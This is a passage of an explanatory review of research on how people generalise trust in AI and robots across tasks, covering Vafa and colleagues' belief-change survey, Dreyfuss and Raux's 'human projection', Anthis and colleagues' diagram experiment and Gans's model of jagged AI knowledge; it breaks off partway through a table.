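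### What predicts a change of belief?

The best predictor was BERT, a small language model from 2018, with an AUC of 0.81. This means that, given a random test pair that changed people's beliefs and a random one that didn't, BERT gave the higher score to the pair that changed beliefs 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A formula that used only whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69.

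People's groupings are fairly regular, but they don't simply follow the benchmarks' task labels. BERT's predictions suggest that a wrong answer in chemistry often changes what people expect on a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom hardly affects what they expect on basic arithmetic. Some respondents explained their reasoning, and one linked two questions because people could look both up online.

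GPT-4 scored only 0.64 on the same prediction task, and Vafa and colleagues suggest that larger models may lose some of the information needed to predict how people generalise. But the comparison with BERT is hardly fair, because GPT-4 had ten examples in its prompt, while BERT was trained on more than 18,000. Llama-2, which is newer and larger than BERT, scored 0.79 after training.

Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right answers did. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT's average predicted chance of a change was 0.46 when the first answer was wrong and 0.32 when it was right. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, since changes were unusually common in BERT's training data. But the survey responses showed the same difference between wrong and right answers.

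Here too, the failures may simply have been more surprising than the successes, so this may not be evidence that failures spread further. Suppose someone expects a model to be right 75% of the time and holds that view as firmly as if she had seen 18 answers. By Bayes' rule, a right answer should raise her estimate by 1.3 points, and a wrong one should lower it by 3.9, three times as much.

### How a better model can do worse in use

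Developers usually compare models on a fixed set of questions. If one model correctly answers every question that another does, and more, it can't score lower on any fixed set. Vafa and colleagues point out that the more capable model can score lower when people choose the questions, because what they ask depends on what they have seen the model do.

In their example, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A better model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. After trying both, a user concludes that the weaker model is only good for arithmetic and that the better one can do any mathematics. If there are 100 questions of each kind, she gives the weaker model 100 questions and it gets them all right. She gives the better model all 300 and it gets 200 right. Switching to the better model lowers her accuracy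 from 100% to 67%, even though that model is no worse on any question.

But she also gets 100 more right answers than before. If a wrong answer harms her as much as a right one helps, she is equally well off with either model. The better model leaves her worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, so the argument matters more for drug doses than for birthday presents.

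Vafa and colleagues also prove that, for almost any two such models, some way of choosing questions will reverse their ranking. In the proof, the better model is asked only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only one it gets right. This shows that a reversal is possible, but not that real users cause one.

The researchers tested eight models on 500 sampled pairs of questions and used BERT to estimate what people would expect of each model. A model scored well if its successes and failures matched those expectations. The researchers then gave mistakes more and more weight. At a threshold of 99%, for instance, a user relies on a model only when she is at least 99% sure it will answer correctly, which makes sense if a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good.

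| Model | Score at 50% threshold | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds but last at 99%. Alpaca, a small model that ranked last at 50%, was best at 99%. These scores are now out of date. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-2 works out an economic quantity correctly and then gets a basic sum wrong, but Mollick reports that the newest Claude model's unevenness no longer comes from simple errors.

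GPT-4 came last, but only 0.013 behind the top model. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so the score mostly measures how much people doubted the model on those questions. On the questions each model failed, people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca about 61%. The score doesn't reflect how many questions each model failed, so a cautious user could still have met far fewer mistakes with GPT-4.

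The test's design also causes part of the reversal. A better model is more likely to get the first question right, which raises people's expectations for the second, even when the model will get it wrong. The survey did not name a model, so people started with the same expectations for GPT-4 as for Alpaca, whereas many real users would have known that GPT-4 was stronger.

The underlying problem arises with new models as well as old ones, whenever an assistant fails at something close to what people have seen it do well. In a recent case, GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on just one of the quantum tasks in PHYRD.

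People seem to be easier to predict than AI. In a small follow-up, Vafa and colleagues had respondents use answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles to predict whether the next answer would be right, without telling them whether a person or an AI had answered. When respondents were confident that the next answer would be right, they were correct more often if it came from a person. They couldn't have applied different rules to people and AI, so the rule they used must have suited people better. But only 15 people supplied the human answers.

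### Robots that fetch lemons and park cars

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied how trust spreads over a much shorter list of tasks. They recruited 32 people and used two machines: a real robot that picked up objects and moved around a room, and a simulated self-driving car that parked and drove through junctions. For each machine, participants sorted 12 tasks by type and difficulty. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the machine with three of the tasks, watched it succeed at two tasks or fail at two, and then rated the same three again.

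After participants watched a household robot do one task, their trust in it for another task of the same type differed by an average of 0.28 points from their trust in it for the first task. For a task of the other type, the average difference was 1.78 points. One participant who had seen the robot pick up a bottle of soda trusted it with a can of chips because the shapes were similar.

Results were similar for a general questionnaire about trust in the robot. Its scores correlated at 0.93 or more with trust in the robot on tasks like those participants had just watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust on tasks of the other type. Participants' overall trust in the robot therefore largely reflected the kind of task they had just seen it do.

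Soh and colleagues conclude that trust also spreads between different types of task, though less. Their evidence for this is weak because they recorded the size of each change in rating and ignored its direction. If one participant moves from 5 to 4 on a whim and another from 4 to 5, the average change is 1 point even though no trust has spread. But such random movement doesn't explain why ratings changed more for similar tasks, since it should affect similar and dissimilar tasks alike.

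Success carried over more easily to easier tasks. Participants who watched the car succeed at a hard task rated easy tasks an average of 1.25 points away from that task. Those who watched it succeed at an easy task rated hard tasks an average of 2.43 points away. Failure may carry over more easily to harder tasks, but the evidence was inconclusive.

The researchers then built models that represented each task as a point in a space and used them to predict the ratings. They converted a short description of each task, such as picking up a lemon, into word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. In training, the models learned to arrange the tasks so that the distances between them matched how trust carried over from one to another in the ratings.

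In the Bayesian model, a success raises the estimate of the machine's ability at that task and, to a lesser degree, at nearby tasks. The strength of the link between two tasks is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between them. It is 1 for identical tasks, 0.78 at a distance of 0.5, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. It has the same role as the correlation r in the formula for reasonable carryover, but each pair of tasks has its own value. One version of the model also starts with imaginary past successes and failures. A task near an imaginary failure begins with low trust, so it takes more good evidence to raise it.

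The neural model predicts trust from a task's position and a running summary of what a person has seen, without assuming that people follow Bayes' rule. The hybrid model performs the Bayesian update and then adds a learned correction. The table shows each model's average error on tasks not in its training data, with trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Household tasks | Driving tasks |
|---|---|---|
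| Trust never changes | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One level of trust for all tasks | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Bayesian, with imaginary past experience | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Neural | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Hybrid | 0.156 | 0.163 |

Knowing which tasks people treat as alike clearly helps predict their trust, but much of the improvement comes from tracking a single level of trust that rises and falls with the robot's performance. The learned task space also produces some odd predictions. After the robot had avoided obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, one model predicted trust of 0.61 for picking up a banana and 0.83 for navigating to the moon.

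### Advisers who share your politics

People's opinions of an adviser can also carry over between clearly dissimilar tasks. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) had Americans sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", an invented category with no rule behind it, and give their views on political statements in between. For both tasks, participants saw answers from four advisers, each with an animal photo. The advisers were presented as earlier participants but were programs. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one adviser was correct on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%.

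Participants received feedback on every shape and then rated each adviser's competence with shapes from 0 to 100.

| Adviser | Right about shapes | Rating, first experiment | Rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares participant's politics | 80% | 75 | 72 |
| Shares participant's politics | 50% | 69 | 67 |
| Has different politics | 80% | 63 | 62 |
| Has different politics | 50% | 56 | 58 |

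Shared politics raised an adviser's rating by 9 to 13 points, while a 30-point advantage in actual accuracy raised it by 4 to 7. The political gap between advisers was twice as large, at 60 points, so the two had about the same effect per point. Politics was unrelated to skill with shapes, so it should have had no effect.

Participants then chose whose answers to see on new shapes. In the first experiment, they more often picked the adviser who shared their politics but was right half the time (30% of choices) than the accurate adviser with different politics (24%). In the second, the difference was smaller (27% against 23%) and not statistically significant.

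These results include only people who passed a test of whether they knew which advisers were more similar to them (97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second). They did not have to show that they knew which advisers were good at shapes, so the experiments probably exaggerate the effect of politics relative to that of accuracy.

Marks and colleagues attribute the spillover mainly to the halo effect, meaning that participants liked the advisers who agreed with them and so thought they were more skilled. Accuracy with shapes had no overall effect on how similar an adviser seemed, so there was little spillover in the other direction. Users might likewise overrate the tax advice of a chatbot that shares their politics, but participants believed that these advisers were people, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

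### Why does opinion spread in some experiments and hardly at all in others?

The survey found little generalisation between tasks. This seems to conflict with the experiment on grammar, travel and pictures, where Biswas and colleagues found that about 3 points in every 10 carried over. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

| Study | What people saw first | One continuing partner? | What they judged | Spread to unlike tasks |
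|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | One answer | No | A single question | Usually none |
| Soh and colleagues | Two demonstrations | Yes | A task | Small and uncertain |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Several confident mistakes | Yes | Single questions | More than half of the drop in bets |
| Biswas and colleagues | Ten answers | Yes | A new task | About 3 points in 10, but uncertain |
| Marks and colleagues | 20 political answers per adviser | Yes | Skill with shapes | 9 to 13 points |

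Some of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured. The survey measured how much each person's estimate changed after an answer, so an optimist who said 80% both times counted as unchanged. The main analysis of the three-task experiment compared levels of belief, so some of the carryover it found may have come from people who were optimistic throughout. When Biswas and colleagues compared people only with themselves, they found almost no carryover, much closer to the survey's result.

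How much an estimate changes also depends on how many answers a person sees. Suppose the person from the earlier example, who expects 75% as if she had seen 18 answers, thinks that two tasks have a correlation of 0.3 and that assistants vary equally on both. One right answer on the first task should raise her estimate for the second by 0.4 points, and few people would change 75 to 75.4. Ten right answers should raise it by 2.7 points, and three right answers out of ten should lower it by 4.8. The same rule therefore produces no visible change in a survey about one answer but a visible change in an experiment with ten. Some people in the survey who left their estimates unchanged may have thought the tasks were connected, but too weakly for one answer to make a visible difference.

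Dhuliawala and colleagues provide some direct evidence on how the number of mistakes affects trust. In a version of their betting game that didn't separate trivia from mathematics, one confidently wrong answer lowered people's later bets by 0.5 cents, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, though seven and nine had no larger effect than five. Several mistakes can therefore change people's opinion of an AI even when a single mistake barely does, at least within one kind of task.

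But a single observation can be enough to change people's trust in other devices. In the surveys about imagined flights, people who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake trusted the autopilot and the landing gear less. They weren't judging a system they would go on using either, so neither the single answer nor the hypothetical model can fully explain why the other survey found so little generalisation. However, they had some reason to connect the devices, which were all part of one aircraft.

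Having the same partner across tasks may still matter, because people can form a general opinion of it. Respondents in the language-model survey had no indication that the model was the same from one pair to the next, so they had no reason to build up an impression of it over the 15 pairs. The clearest contrast is the study by Marks and colleagues, where participants knew they were dealing with the same advisers on politics and shapes. Those tasks share no skill, so the credit must have spread through participants' opinion of the adviser and not through any likeness between the tasks.

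The choice between single questions and whole tasks probably matters instead because it affects how much people can tell from the question itself. Someone who reads a simple sum may be 95% sure that a model will get it right, regardless of how it answered a question about a sitcom. Participants about to plan travel with a simulated assistant knew much less about what was coming, so their opinion of the assistant had more influence. The betting game partly tests this explanation. Its players judged single questions, but the fictional premises gave them little basis for predicting whether the answers would be right, and distrust still spread.

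None of these experiments changed one condition while holding the others fixed, so it is uncertain which conditions matter most. The amount of evidence has the best support, because Bayes' rule predicts its effect and a similar effect appeared in the betting game. If the amount of evidence does matter, one wrong opening time would hardly change the student's view of her assistant's tax advice, but a week of bad itineraries could, especially if she can't tell from a tax question how likely the assistant is to get it right.

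## Do people assume that AI finds hard what humans find hard?

People expect an AI to do worse on problems that people find hard, and they lose more confidence in it when it fails at an easy one. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this "human projection", meaning that people assume the features of a task that predict human success, such as its difficulty, also predict AI success. Human projection is clear in what people say they expect, but its effect on how they use an AI, or what they will pay for it, is less certain.

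### One level of ability

Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people judge AI the way a teacher judges a pupil. A teacher who sees a pupil get 7 × 8 wrong will worry about the rest of the test, but she learns little from a wrong answer to the hardest question. In their theory, people assume that anyone who does a task, human or AI, has a single level of ability in that field. Success becomes more likely as ability rises and less likely as the task gets harder.

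The theory also assumes that success on a hard task is good evidence that a performer is strong, and that failure on an easy task is good evidence that it is weak. Suppose a strong AI would get 98% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones right, and a weak AI 80% and 20%. The strong AI then succeeds on hard tasks 3.5 times as often as the weak one, and the weak AI fails easy tasks ten times as often as the strong one. A user who thinks her AI is equally likely to be strong or weak expects it to get 45% of hard tasks right. By Bayes' rule, one result should change her beliefs as follows.

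| What the AI does first | Chance that it is strong | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 9% | 25% |
| Fails a hard task | 27% | 34% |
| Succeeds at an easy task | 55% | 48% |
| Succeeds at a hard task | 78% | 59% |

So far this is sound reasoning about anyone whose difficulties the user knows. Projection enters when she has to guess what is difficult for an AI:

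perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

She judges the AI exactly as she would a person if λ is 1, and correctly sees what is hard for the AI if λ is 0. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula by assuming that people have only a vague sense of what is hard for AI and start from what they know about humans. The vaguer that sense is, the closer λ is to 1.

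Projecting human difficulty onto an AI misleads users when the AI's success doesn't depend on what humans find hard. If an AI gets 82% of problems right whether people find them easy or hard, its failure on an easy problem is no worse a sign than its failure on a hard one. A user who projects will still take the easy failure as a sign that the AI is weak.

### What people expected of ChatGPT at maths

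Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard the problem was for people. That score is now out of date, since the best current models can do research-level calculations in physics.

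The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. For every 10-point increase in human difficulty, predicted success fell by 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. People gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of success on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. Their average prediction for ChatGPT, 80%, was almost exactly right, but they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

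The gentler slope for ChatGPT may reflect people's high expectations of it, rather than a weaker assumption that it finds hard what humans find hard. They thought ChatGPT was better at maths than a typical person, which left less room for their expectations to differ between easy and hard problems. Among the 10% of participants most optimistic about humans, expectations of humans fell by 3.5 points for every 10 points of difficulty, close to the figure for ChatGPT. People may therefore have treated ChatGPT much like a person who is good at maths.

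Participants' predictions were of little use for ChatGPT. When people's expectations for a problem were 10 points higher, humans were 5.8 points more likely to get it right, but ChatGPT was only 0.6 points more likely. The experiment may also have encouraged projection, since participants had to solve each problem themselves before predicting the answer. Its difficulty may therefore have been fresher in their minds than it would be for a user who hands the problem straight to a chatbot.

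### How good a guide is human difficulty?

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested Google's Bard, another chatbot of the time, and projection would have worked better for it. Bard's success fell by about 3 points for every 10 points of human difficulty, which is nearly the slope people expected of ChatGPT, though they would have overrated Bard by more than 10 points on average. GPT-4's success started at 98% on the easiest problems and fell by only about 1 point for every 10 points of human difficulty.

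More recent tests give mixed results. *HUME* (2025) compared people with language models on 19 combinations of task and language that all involved judging the meaning of texts. The difficulty rankings for people and models had a correlation of 0.52. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that people had failed in all three attempts.

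In other studies, how hard people found a task was a poor guide to how well models did it. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words, such as "data" and "papa", that over 80% of people found in letter puzzles but models missed more than 92% of the time. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled studies of language models that mark pupils' short answers. The models were not reliably better at marking questions on which human markers agreed with each other.

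A user who knows nothing else about an AI can therefore reasonably start by assuming that it finds hard what humans find hard, but she should drop that assumption quickly when the evidence contradicts it. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call this projection a bias, because most users can't know which tasks resemble an AI's training. Projection may even help the student with the scholarship. If she finds tax law harder than commas, projection will lead her to expect less of her assistant on tax, which is correct in the invented profile.

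### What people learn from one answer

To test how people react to evidence, Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants how likely ChatGPT was to solve one hard problem. They then revealed its result on a different problem, which was either easy or hard, and asked again. This part of the study used answers from 809 people who judged ChatGPT and 231 who judged a person.

| Comparison | Extra change for a person | Extra change for ChatGPT |
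|---|---|---|
| Hard success instead of easy success | Raised expectations by about 16 more points | Raised expectations by about 13 more points |
| Easy failure instead of hard failure | Lowered expectations by about 11 more points | Lowered expectations by about 5 more points |

These figures are the researchers' slopes multiplied by the difference in difficulty between the two sets of problems. All four effects are in the direction that projection predicts, but for ChatGPT the extra damage from failing an easy problem is modest.

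One possible reason is that people also generalise between tasks that look alike. Failure on a hard problem resembles the hard problem they are about to predict, which gives them a separate reason to lower their expectations of ChatGPT. Failure on an easy problem might lower expectations for other easy problems more than failure on a hard problem would, but the experiment did not test this. *Human learning about AI performance* (Raux, 2023), the plan for the study, explains that expectations for easy problems already averaged over 90%, which left little room to measure a rise.

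Mistakes on easy tasks may also be easier to notice. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of the brain's response to errors by automated agents, offers this explanation for why operators distrust automation that fails at tasks they could easily do themselves. The explanation can't account for much of the ChatGPT result, because the researchers told participants whether each answer was right.

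In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated an AI that had to spot anyone near the tracks. A miss lowered its rating by about 30 points even when the person was barely visible, and by about 12 more when a human would have seen the person easily. Here too, the failure itself lowered ratings more than its strangeness did. However, participants rated the performance they had just watched and did not predict how the AI would do next.

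### Why projection can lead to all-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux consider a firm that has easy and hard tasks and can give each kind to people or to an AI. In their experiment on this choice, people succeeded at 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded at 66% of both, so the best policy is to use people for the easy tasks and the AI for the hard ones.

A firm that fully projects can't settle on this policy, because it believes that one level of ability determines success on both kinds of task. It therefore expects an AI that beats people at one to beat them at the other. The table shows what such a firm would conclude if ability and difficulty combine as in a standard formula for scoring school tests.

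| Tasks the firm gives the AI | What it sees | What it concludes | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 66%, against 23% for people | The AI would get 96% of easy tasks right | Uses the AI for everything |
| Easy only | 66%, against 78% for people | The AI would get 14% of hard tasks right | Stops using the AI |
| Both | 66% on each | The AI's true rates are about 90% and 42% | Keeps using the AI for everything |
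| Neither | Nothing | Any low opinion of the AI can survive | Keeps avoiding the AI |

The third row looks odd, because the firm can see that the AI gets fewer than 90% of easy tasks right. But the theory assumes that the firm never questions its belief in a single scale. The firm therefore looks for the one level of ability that best fits both results, and that level is higher than the human level. On ten tasks of each kind, the firm would get about 13.2 right this way, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 without the AI.

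Some separate evidence suggests that people think of an AI as having a single ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) used a similar statistical model and found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

### Morgan and the black box

The experiment tested whether a less human-like presentation would make all-or-nothing adoption rarer. Participants made 60 choices, 30 for each kind of maths problem. Each time, they gave a problem to a person or to the AI, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

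One group of 59 people used an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and displayed its answers as if someone were typing them. Another 58 people used the same AI under the name "black box", with instructions that avoided describing it as an agent. At the end, 34% of the Morgan group chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% in the black-box group.

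In both groups, most people settled on the mixed policy, which a fully projecting firm would never keep. This shows that 60 results were enough for most participants to notice that the AI's strengths differed from a person's. It doesn't refute Dreyfuss and Raux, who predicted only that a human-like presentation would increase the share of people who project fully.

It is less clear that the black-box presentation worked by reducing projection. Before the 60 choices, people expected Morgan to solve 89% of easy problems and 79% of hard ones, and the black box to solve 75% and 63%. The black-box presentation lowered both expectations but did not shrink the gap. By the end, both groups had largely stopped expecting the AI to do worse on hard problems. The Morgan group now rated the AI and humans almost equally on easy problems, at 71% and 72%, while the black-box group rated the AI at 61% and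 humans at 69%.

A lower general opinion of the AI could therefore explain part of the difference in adoption. Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for what participants had expected at the start, and the difference stayed at about 20 percentage points. A general dislike of black boxes is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation. But one stated percentage is a rough measure of a person's opinion, so the adjustment may not have fully accounted for it.

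An earlier sample of 309 people provides more direct evidence about generalisation. Before seeing any results, people who expected 10 points more of Morgan on easy problems also expected 4.5 points more on hard ones. For the black box, the figure was 1.5 points. After the 60 choices, the figures fell to 2.6 for Morgan and 0.7 for the black box, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Even the initial difference may only reflect some people's general optimism, as in the three-task experiment.

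In that sample, too, fewer people chose the black box for everything, but no more people found the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants had misjudged which problems were harder for humans, so for the second sample they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". The benefit of a less human-like presentation may therefore depend on users knowing what kind of task they face.

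### Human-like manner and trust

Studies of human-like AI usually measure how much people trust it, not how widely they generalise across tasks, and some find that human-likeness has little effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared human-like with neutral descriptions of language models and recommendation systems. For all but one outcome, the evidence favoured no difference.

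People may also judge how competent an AI is separately from how human it seems. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) covered more than 2,000 interactions by 115 people. A model's apparent competence predicted how much people trusted it but did not predict how human it seemed to them. Its apparent warmth predicted both. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 270 Reddit users about an assistant built into a page. Among users who thought it equally intelligent, those who saw it as more human-like also thought it cared more about their interests, but did not reliably rate its ability higher.

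Mao and colleagues also showed some users three functions and others only one. Those who saw three thought the assistant could do more kinds of things, but they did not reliably think it was more intelligent. The distinction is useful for general-purpose assistants, because a user can know that a chatbot handles both grammar and tax without expecting it to handle tax well.

None of these studies contradicts the result with Morgan. A name and a friendly manner could make people apply human standards to an AI without making them trust it more on average. The smart-home experiment compared one voice with four, but all its assistants sounded human, so it doesn't resolve the question.

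### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

Difficulty is only one feature that people might project onto AI. Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey chooses from answers that people have checked, so it typically errs by giving good advice on the wrong question. When a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, one answer explained where in the car to install the seat, and another discussed brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person might make the first mistake and would be unlikely to make the second.

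The researchers found five such pairs among real conversations. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but thought a reasonable human would be much more likely to make one mistake than the other. Then 905 people who were parents, expecting a child or trying to have one read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the more humanlike mistakes, and the other half saw the less humanlike ones.

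Trust fell 75% more after the strange mistakes than after the human ones, and people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw strange mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a list of articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is better evidence of a change in behaviour.

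Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that people rejected Dewey, a chatbot that is usually right, because they judged it by human standards. But some participants may have thought the car-seat answer was useful. The parents who rated the answers were warned that some might look useful at a glance, while participants in the main experiment were only told, in general terms, to read carefully. Strange mistakes may also be a stronger sign than ordinary ones that a chatbot will make more mistakes. The study did not measure this, so Dewey's high average accuracy doesn't rule it out.

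### A test with diagrams

Partly because of Dreyfuss and Raux's results, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard ones. Their paper, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found no clear sign of this in how much people would pay.

The study's 577 American participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, such as a chain of three boxes or a larger chart with a fork. They predicted each result before seeing it. Depending on the group, the tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

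Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a prize of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the random price and wrote a prompt for the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. Someone who cares only about average winnings and thinks the tool will succeed half the time should bid 25 cents.

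| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents |

People therefore bid less after seeing more errors, as expected. But they bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. That difference, about 1 cent before rounding, could easily be due to chance, and it was no larger when people had seen several errors instead of one.

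The result rules out a large effect but not a modest one. Given the sampling error, easy errors could have lowered bids by 3 cents or slightly more, as much as two additional errors did. In the maths experiment, an easy failure lowered expectations of ChatGPT by about 5 points more than a hard one did. On a 50-cent prize, that difference is worth 2.5 cents, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to.

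### Why easy errors might matter less for bids

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unusual pattern of errors if they can see the pattern. They distinguish between how well an AI's strengths match what a user expected and how sure the user is of those strengths. For example, nobody is confused that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless at conversation. In the experiment, participants saw diagrams roughly in order from simple to complex, or the reverse, so the errors were clustered. They then saw a summary of the results. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams did not need to guess at its general ability.

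If people did learn the pattern, easy errors should make them bid less on simple new diagrams and more on complex ones. The main tests used the average bid over all the new diagrams, where these changes could cancel out. Projection predicts instead that easy errors lower bids on all of them. Comparing bids on simple and complex diagrams separately would help tell these explanations apart.

The range of difficulty may also have been too narrow. In the maths experiment, about 9% of people got the easy problems wrong, and at least 77% got the hard ones wrong. A diagram with seven boxes takes longer to draw than one with three, but most people could draw either. Participants generally expected complex diagrams to need more attempts with the tool, but a mistake on a complex diagram may have surprised them almost as much as a mistake on a simple one.

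Bids also depended on more than participants' beliefs about the tool. Participants had to write the prompt themselves, so their confidence in their own writing affected their bids, as did their willingness to gamble. Before and after the experiment, they also rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". These ratings of AI in general became 0.09 points less favourable after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). Projection predicts a shift in this direction, but the shift is small and comes from a secondary measure and a one-sided test, which can detect an effect in only one direction.

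Easy errors may matter more to people who know little about AI. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found that among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. They corrected for multiple comparisons, but the margin of error they report is about as small as the one for the whole sample. This is surprising because the comparison includes only a fraction of two groups, so the finding needs a new test.

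Neither team tested whether failing at an easy task lowers people's trust in an AI's ability to do other kinds of work. One study used only diagrams, and the other used only maths problems. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see some abilities as more closely related than others, which would fit the finding by Vafa and colleagues that people rarely generalise between unrelated questions. On that view, a misplaced comma would make the student doubt her assistant's spelling, but would affect her view of its tax advice only if she thinks grammar and tax draw on the same ability.

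## What does it cost to know only the assistant's average quality?

Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of grammar questions, 80% of travel questions and 35% of tax questions. A user asks about all three equally often, and working alone she would be right 60% of the time on each. The assistant's average is 70%. If she trusts it 70% on every question, her trust matches that average, but it is 25 points too low for grammar, 10 points too low for travel and 35 points too high for tax.

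Since 70% is better than 60%, she hands over everything and gets 70% right. If she kept the tax questions for herself, she would get 78.3% right. Over 60 requests, handing over everything leads to 18 mistakes instead of 13, and the five extra mistakes are all about tax.

Her misjudgements about grammar and travel do no harm, because she would delegate those tasks anyway. An error in trust only does harm when it changes what she does. Another user, who would be right 75% of the time alone, might also expect the assistant to be right 70% of the time on every task. He would delegate nothing and get 75% right, when he could get 83.3% by delegating grammar and travel. Trusting the assistant equally on every task lowers both users' accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, in her case because she delegates too much and in his because he delegates too little.

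The loss also depends on how often each task comes up. If 18 of her 20 requests are about grammar, one is about travel and one is about tax, she gets 91.25% right by delegating everything and 92.5% by answering the tax question herself. She could easily miss a difference of 1.25 points, although one wrong tax answer may harm her more than a year of comma errors.

### Gaps in what an AI knows

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) studies the same problem for a user with too many kinds of task to list. He places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number, which drifts randomly from task to task along the line, so answers tend to differ more between distant tasks. The AI has the exact answer at scattered places, which Gans calls knowledge points. For a task between two of these points, it estimates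 the answer by drawing a straight line between the two known answers.

If the gap between two knowledge points has length X and the task lies at distance d from one end, the expected squared error is d × (X − d) / X. This error is 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2, and 2 in the middle of a gap of length 8. The average over a whole gap is X/6. The user may know how good the AI is overall, but she can't see the gaps, so she doesn't know whether her question is close to a knowledge point.

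Even a correct average can mislead a user. Gans compares the AI to a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average gap is 5 metres, but the long gaps make up 80% of the bridge, so the gap at a random spot averages 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 metres. This is an example of the inspection paradox, which arises here because a random spot is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

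An evaluation that gives every gap equal weight will therefore make the AI look more accurate than it is for its users. In the bridge example, it would report an average squared error of 0.83, while users would experience 1.13. A firm that can tolerate an error of 1 would buy the AI based on that figure, but its staff would do worse using it for everything than not using it at all. Gans adds that staff may delegate even when they know this, because delegating saves them effort and the firm bears the consequences of the mistakes.

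### When is it worth using an AI blindly?

Suppose the knowledge points are scattered completely at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. The average gap is then 1/λ, but the gap containing a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. Dividing 2/λ by 6 gives an expected squared error of 1/(3λ).

Gans sets the benefit of using the AI on a task at 1 − error/q, where q is the error at which the AI is no better than the user's alternative. q is large when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. A user who must use the AI for everything or not at all should use it only if q is at least 1/(3λ), where λ is the average number of knowledge points per unit. With one knowledge point every 5 units on average, q has to be at least 1.67.

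A user who could see the expected error on each task would do better, because she would use the AI only where that error was below q. The table gives the benefit per task, calculated from Gans's formulas. The benefit would be 1 for an AI that never made mistakes.

| User's tolerance for error (q) | Uses the AI for everything or nothing | Sees the expected error on each task |
|---|---|---|
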